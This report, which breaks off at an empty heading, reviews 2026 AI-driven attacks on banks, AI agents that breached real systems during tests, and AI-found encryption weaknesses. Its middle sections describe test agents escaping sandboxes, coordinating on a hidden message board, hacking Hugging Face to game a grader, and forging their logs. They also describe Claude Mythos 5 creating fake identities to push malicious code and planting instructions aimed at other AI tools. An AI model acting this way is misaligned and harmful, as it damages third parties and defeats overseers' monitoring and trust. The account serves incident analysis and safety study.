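Better-documented attacks on financial firms followed in the autumn. In South Korea, at least seven institutions, including Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, lost personal data on at least 68,000 people in breaches that became public on 30 September. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that officials suspected ARTEX AI was used, a Chinese suite of agents built to test a network's defences by attacking it.

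The security company CrowdStrike confirmed this after finding the attacker's files on open servers. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, says ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code, but at least some of those sessions ran on other companies' models, including Grok. It isn't clear whether the attacker also used Claude itself. Some of the breaches caused outages. The files showed no specific plan to make money.

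These were probably not the first known hacks of the financial sector by AI agents, although Smalley calls them that. Trend Micro, a security company, had identified a campaign in which agents attacked Brazilian financial firms, and OffSeq's *Vibe Hacking* dates the campaign's start to April 2026.

In India the attackers did take money. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports on warnings from CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, and I4C, the government's cybercrime centre. In some incidents the intruders altered business records or the list of people who could approve payments, then let the normal payment process run, so no alarm went off. In one campaign, AI tools cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial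 firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026), the thieves sent money to intermediary accounts at several banks, then quickly moved it on or withdrew it.

I4C put the unauthorised transactions at several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million), but CERT-In hasn't disclosed a total. Warnings had a limited effect. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that attackers returned to some firms that had not fully fixed known weaknesses, and that they favoured weekends and holidays.

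The largest number of reported targets comes from Latin America. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports a security startup's finding that a group called CyberCartel had used agents against more than 400 financial targets. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says the group stole passwords and other details from over 400 institutions. The first account is safer to rely on because it claims only that the group attacked these targets, not that it stole from all of them.

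### Energy companies and other infrastructure

The cases involving energy companies became public in August and September 2026, though the attacks were older. Gambit traced a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in June, and Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* lists an Australian energy utility among the victims. Anthropic describes criminals from the ShinyHunters collective who broke into another energy company and claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Affiliates of the collective also stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider. One of them ran a searchable database that included about 400,000 records stolen from a telecoms or internet company, with bank account numbers.

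Most of these cases are data thefts. The charger incident would be the closest to interference with physical equipment, but that claim comes from the criminals themselves. Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, also says AI agents may have assisted an October attack on refrigeration systems in France.

### Weaker attackers or faster ones

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said much the same about the bank hacks. The Monterrey attack is good evidence for this, because Claude supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker didn't appear to have. Another example is the French-speaking activist, who used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites.

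The other view is that AI mostly speeds up known methods against poorly defended targets. Dragos leans this way, as does *AI Security 2026* (2026) from Sophos, which sells security software. The Sophos report describes a ransomware attacker who used about a dozen agents to write and test malware. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, but the methods weren't new. Agents also fail at times, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* notes that Aur0ra's agent didn't always achieve its goals.

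The second view explains more of the cases up to the summer of 2026. The evidence that the attackers lacked skill is weaker than it seems. One of the Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company, and the Mexican attacker could hack by hand. Leaving the logs in public was careless, but it does not show a lack of skill.

However, criminals are starting to use AI for more than known methods. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reports that Google has identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, the first such case it has found. Large South Korean banks may not be poorly defended targets either, though any big bank can have a neglected server. In India, I4C found that attackers were getting in through unpatched software and badly configured machines.

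Speed makes an attack more dangerous even if its methods are old. Suppose a bank's security team takes 12 hours to respond to an alert on a Sunday. An intruder who needs three days to get from the first machine to the payment system leaves the team 60 hours to prevent the theft, but one who needs three hours will have taken the money nine hours before the team responds. Patching and segmentation help by keeping intruders out or slowing them down. An older precaution for payments is to have a second person, working from separate records, confirm any change to who gets paid before the money leaves. This check does not depend on how fast the intruder is, and CERT-In's findings suggest the Indian firms lacked it.

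## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, unlike in the criminal cases, where a person chose the target. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In a separate test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Both cases were public by early August, and that month the chair of the Financial Stability Board called AI hacking the most immediate AI-related concern for the financial system.

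### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark built from 898 real software flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. However, all the sandboxes could reach the same internal server, which supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used this server to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

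The trouble began in May, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files it needed, so it tried to break into the package server to reach the internet. The attempt failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and by 26 May some of them had internet access.

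OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, when the people leading the response still hadn't realized that the agents were communicating.

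The agents had a new board within about a day. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and posted them for the others. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

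Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a group of machines there. That set off an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

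### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available in a version with more safeguards.

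METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grading worked. They didn't need to steal the answers, because they had worked out how to generate them within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a grader would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Many of the tasks can't be solved that way, so the agents looked for ways to fool the grader.

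OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the break-in didn't improve their score.

OpenAI emphasizes agents' online searches for solutions more than METR does, but both trace the attack to tasks that the agents couldn't solve honestly. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

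Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. One wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, then treated another agent's message saying "GO" as authorisation. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals made little difference, because hundreds of other agents carried on.

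METR's account of the motive is less certain than its count of the messages. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search and summarise them. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Some records were also partly false, because the agents had developed a way to run one command while the log showed another. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the records. All the examples it found were small, obvious trials, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to spot.

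### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In a much smaller test, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks and asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI reports that in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

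In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one maintainer into accepting the change. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding tools. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

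Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but this isn't a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and public notes that later agents found and used. AISI also worded the task wrongly in some runs, so it seemed to have no permitted solution. The wording error can't be the full explanation, though, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

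### Replaying the attack

In July, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" that were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the episode was a misunderstanding that clearer information should have prevented. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

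With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that attacking would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. After the investigators added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The instruction therefore did much more than the evidence, cutting the attack rate from 100% to 12%. With only 25 replays, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, which is far too high for anyone to rely on an instruction alone. (The instruction was in the model's own notes. It might have worked better in the original task.)

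Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI or part of the exercise because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The investigators found many clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated and no invalid ones that the maintainer was real. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes favor the second conclusion too, so the investigators' term, "motivated reasoning", seems fair.

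Mythos 5 was the worst case, but five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

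These replays are weaker evidence because they were simulations, and a model that identified them as simulations was right. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. Opus 5.5 may also have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October as AISI's findings. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The difference matters to anyone using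 the newer models, because the benefits of better training should continue outside tests, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not.

### What carries over to ordinary use

Neither test resembled the way most people use these models.

| Condition | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Deliberately allowed |
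| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents, some running for days | 122 runs |
| Tasks | Many impossible by the intended route | Hard, and misworded in some runs |
| Live monitoring designed for the test | None | None |

Safeguards would probably have made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim may be slightly overstated, because OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight.

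Even safeguards that cut the number of attackers a hundredfold may not be enough at this scale. If one agent in 50 would attack something without safeguards, 20,000 agents would include 400 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave four. In July a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. Four attackers could do a lot of damage if the other agents can read their messages and are willing to help.

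The agents also used an unusual amount of computing power. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to the very large amount of reasoning they did. Few customers would pay for thousands of agents to spend days on one problem, although a government or a rich criminal group might.

Of the test conditions, impossible tasks are the most likely to recur in ordinary use, since office work is full of missing files and broken links. The first attempted break-in at OpenAI came from an agent working with a spreadsheet, which shows that an agent may try to break into a system even when it hasn't been set a hacking task. But this happened in training, where a model earns rewards for finishing, so a released model might not do the same for a customer. Internet access is also common in ordinary use, because many agents need it to do their jobs.

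In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Given how many people use these models, the rate in ordinary use is probably very low, at least for behaviour as blatant as this. Companies that give agents passwords and let them run overnight should still tell the agents what is off limits, and limit the damage an agent can do if it ignores the instruction.

### When the defenders' AI refuses to help

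Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of language models, which it uses to pick out the important warnings because its security systems produce far more than people can read. It then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruders had touched.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with frontier models from commercial providers. Their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands, which look the same whether a victim or an attacker submits them. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

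METR's investigators were also hindered by GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards until OpenAI switched them off, which METR calls crucial to its work. Most victims of an attack can't ask an AI company to do that outside business hours.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured how common such refusals are. They gave ten models requests based on 430 vulnerable programs, ranging from explaining a flaw to writing a full exploit. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded at risky tasks (59–64%) about as often as at safe ones (62–68%).

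This benchmark doesn't include the analysis of an attacker's log, so it doesn't show how often a company in Hugging Face's position would be refused help. It does suggest that the problem is hard to fix, because a filter is unlikely to do better than the people who define what it should block, and those people sometimes disagree. When security experts rated how close certain requests came to a usable attack, any two of them placed a request on the same side of the cutoff only 82% of the time.

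Hugging Face advises companies to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a model that can run on their own machines. This seems right, particularly for a bank, whose logs may contain customer data as well as passwords. Approval under a scheme such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber might prevent the refusals, but the bank would have to apply in advance and would still be sending its data to an outside company.

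Using AI to analyze records faster can also introduce errors. METR's AI analysts once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. A bank that makes the same kind of mistake could restart a payment system while the intruder still has a way in. It therefore makes sense to have a model find the important events in the log and people check them before anyone acts on them.

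### Changes to testing

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work. If the 27 June alert had counted as severe, this rule would have given the on-call staff much less discretion to let the run continue. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task looks impossible and report it.

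UK AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Tests without internet access are somewhat less realistic, since human attackers have it.

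Monitoring might have worked better on OpenAI's agents than on Mythos 5, because OpenAI's agents often wrote that they were doing something unauthorised. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets weren't real, and a monitor that treats this as true won't flag the activity. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason.

Anthropic found four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. In each case, an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases but missed one from January. A later search of 481 million records found no others as serious. This suggests that such cases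 are rare, but the January one went unnoticed for about seven months.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, The Decoder reports. For now, companies can choose whether to do so. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about what to write. Outside testing is also voluntary. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released that model in September without giving it to AISI first, which it had never done before. Nobody has established a link between that decision and the July incident.

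### Questions of liability

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The Record still expected the incident to raise questions about liability. OpenAI can point out that its agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, and that it published a detailed account of its failures. But that account also contains some of the best evidence against OpenAI, which already had safeguards it didn't apply to these tests and admits that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the technical report. The alert on 27 June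 may be the hardest to explain, because it came two weeks before the break-in and led staff to the same benchmark and the same kind of message board.

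## New results on encryption in late 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited mistakes in particular programs that their makers could correct. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies testing their models also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which no single maker can patch. Two sets of findings became public within three days, and many people confused them. Anthropic published an attack, harmless for now, on encryption designed for the future. The US government then revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption people use today, but it kept the details secret.

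### What encryption does for a payment

When someone opens a banking app, the phone and the bank's server need a secret key to scramble what they send each other. Key establishment is the method they use to agree on that key over a network where strangers may be listening. A digital signature proves where a message came from. The sender computes it from the message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The phone uses signatures to confirm that it has reached the real bank, and it refuses software updates that lack their maker's signature. Banks can check payment instructions the same way.

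Both methods rely on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest systems, relies on multiplication. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes some trial and error. For the 600-digit numbers that RSA commonly uses, no published method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation and much shorter keys.

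Most of the world relies on these two systems. The React flaw threatened only sites that ran certain versions of React, but a way to reverse one of these calculations with little computing power would expose every system that depends on it, however carefully its programmers had worked. An attacker could pose as any bank, or sign a malicious update that phones would accept as genuine.

Cryptographers call a system broken as soon as an attack needs clearly less work than the designers promised, even if the attack is still too slow to use. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about 11 trillion years. A new attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need 40,000 years on the same machine, and one that took 2⁸⁰ steps would need two weeks. Cryptographers would call both of these breaks, but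 only the two-week attack would let anybody steal anything, and the attacker might have to spend another two weeks on the next key.

### Post-quantum standards

A quantum computer, which exploits the physics of very small particles, could reverse both calculations quickly if it were large enough. Nobody has built one that large, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built. Meghji (2026) argues in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* that adversaries are already collecting financial traffic for this purpose.

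Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the three standards are to replace the older methods of key establishment and signing.

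The underlying problem resembles school algebra, where two equations are enough to find two unknowns. With hundreds of unknowns and a small random error added to each equation, the usual method magnifies the errors until the answer is useless, and nobody has published a fast alternative.

An ordinary 256-by-256 grid of coefficients contains 65,536 numbers. NIST's standards use structured lattices, in which each row of such a grid is a shifted copy of the first row with some signs changed, so 256 numbers describe the whole grid. This makes keys much smaller, but it also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

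### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic published four papers about lattices on 30 November 2026. Unreleased Claude models had found the results, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports. Two weeks earlier Anthropic had shown them to several outside cryptographers, who published their verdict on the same day as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG stands for Cryptography Incident Review Group.)

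The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the number of steps grows far more slowly with block size than cryptographers had thought. If an attack on blocks of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the number of steps by 2²⁵⁶. If the attack instead takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps, the same doubling increases the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These numbers only illustrate the growth, and Anthropic's attack takes vastly more steps.

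The algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. No computer will ever do that much work, and earlier attacks need far less. The standards also avoid the case where the algorithm gains most, because their stronger versions use more blocks of the same size, 256.

CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but can't say whether the improvements will matter in practice. It also mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices, which work on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are.

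The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems, mainly those built on unstructured lattices, which have no repeating pattern. Anthropic also said it had found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, and no better attack on structured or unstructured systems using an ordinary computer. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in.

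Official bodies took the same view. NIST (2026) assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

CIRG advises against waiting for something better than structured lattices, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics. A well-designed hybrid stays secure unless an attacker breaks both schemes.

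### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies were CISA, the White House's cyber office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the faster transition.

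At first it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said they didn't. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers, but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

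AI had a part in finding the weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies are not publishing their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did.

| | Lattice papers | Secret weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption affected | Some post-quantum systems | Some systems now in use, not named |
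| Who found them | Unreleased Claude models | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models |
| Quantum computer needed? | Yes | Not public |
| Danger today | None in practice | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |
| Details published? | Yes | No |

The official remedy is to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace the methods for key establishment and signatures. The weaknesses are therefore presumably in those methods, not in the encryption of data once both sides have a key.

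*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects more specific claims, none of them confirmed. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove and inferred that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, the most common of these curves, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense.

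Valsorda's inference is reasonable but not strong. As Matishak and Martin point out, none of the algorithms on the list was approved for national security systems, so the NSA may just have been repeating its rules. The agency also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought RSA of that size was about to be broken. Schneier's source makes a problem with P-256 more likely, but doesn't show whether an attack would take two weeks or 40,000 years.

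Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That would fit an attack that is possible but very expensive. However, Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would probably not hurry like this over a purely theoretical problem, although their modern systems make migrating easier and they have a public example to set.

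The case for secrecy is stronger for weaknesses in encryption algorithms than for ordinary software flaws. Someone who gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw can expect a patch by then, while replacing an encryption algorithm takes years. But the secret may not last, because two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

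The US government may try to control the research as well. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. They said the agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any important finding. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research. The NSA has since disputed the reports of a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

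### Why replacement takes years

A patch usually changes a few lines of one program and requires no changes to the other machines that program communicates with. A new encryption algorithm works only if the machines at both ends of a connection support it. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the task as replacing algorithms in protocols, applications, hardware, firmware and infrastructure without interrupting operations.

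Even the size of the signatures causes problems. A 256-bit elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420. If a payment message reserves 64 bytes for the signature, somebody has to change the message format and then every program that reads it.

Some of the work involves physical equipment. Banks keep their most important keys in tamper-resistant boxes, and payment cards and cash machines hold others. A controller in a power station may run for 20 years and check its updates with an algorithm that its maker built into the chip. The NSA warns that organisations that now buy equipment without post-quantum protection may later face "costly hardware replacement".

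A bank also has to find out where it uses encryption, which is hard when much of its software comes from suppliers. Then it has to run the old and new algorithms side by side until everyone it deals with has switched. An attacker who can forge signatures that use the old algorithms remains dangerous as long as anyone accepts them. Suppose a payment network has 300 member banks, and each has a 99% chance of being ready by the deadline. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 5% chance that all 300 will be ready. If any aren't, the network must either postpone the switch or cut them off.

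Switching to post-quantum encryption is much easier when a few companies control both ends of the connection. Whitehouse says that it already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. The 70% figure probably refers to key establishment. Digital signatures are harder to replace because every device that checks them has to change too.

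The official deadlines allow for all this work:

| Who | What has to move | By when |
|---|---|---|
| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Key establishment in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The US dates come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June, before the government announced the new discoveries. They may change, as Soghoian says NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. He also worries about moving too quickly. Companies spent years preparing their computers for the year 2000, and a panicked migration would involve changes on a similar scale without the years of testing. As with urgent patches, a mistake could stop payments even without an attack.

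### What banks and investors heard

Investors reacted although nobody had reported an attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while cybersecurity shares soared. Bitcoin is unusually exposed because anyone who can produce the right signature can spend the coins, and the signatures rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve. If a thief forged a signature, no bank could reverse the payment.

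On 2 December Katharine Braddick, head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in their encryption, but left the existing migration deadlines unchanged, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) says that on the same day the Bank of England told lenders to migrate as soon as possible. The authority is part of the Bank, so these are probably two accounts of one message. They are compatible if the deadlines are the latest acceptable dates, which is how Whitehouse described the NCSC's own deadlines when he said they "aren't optional".

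Sexton (2026), in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data*, was still asking on 4 December whether the US Federal Reserve would repeat the warnings from abroad. American banks may have to move quickly whatever the Fed decides. Meghji argued in September that their hardest deadline comes from foreign supervisors and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks.

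Banks can do most of the planning without knowing which algorithm is weak, since the post-quantum standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves. The missing details matter more for decisions over the next year or two. If only P-256 is weak, a bank could protect some systems fairly quickly by switching to a larger curve or to 3,072-bit RSA, but that work would be wasted if the problem is wider. Until someone publishes the details, it makes sense to start with systems where a forged signature could move money or install software, and with data that will still be sensitive in ten years. New encryption can't protect data that spies have already recorded.

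## The alarm among finance ministers, central banks and bank executives

The alarm among finance officials began in Washington on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By the time the Bank of England told lenders in December to hurry with new encryption, its governor had been warning about AI and hacking for eight months.

### The meeting at the US Treasury

That Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of America's largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they called in Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase couldn't attend.

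Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models that might follow, and to take precautions. Some people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence signalled a worry about systemic risk. They said it had nothing to do with the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

The meeting was probably less rushed than it sounds. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a gathering of their lobby group, and Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before announcing it.

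Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release until officials had "figured everything out", whereas Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. Both accounts could be true, but Hassett's made it sound as if the government had judged the model dangerous.

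The public evidence at this point came almost entirely from Anthropic, and none of its examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was an attack on a web browser that let a criminal's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

### The IMF spring meetings

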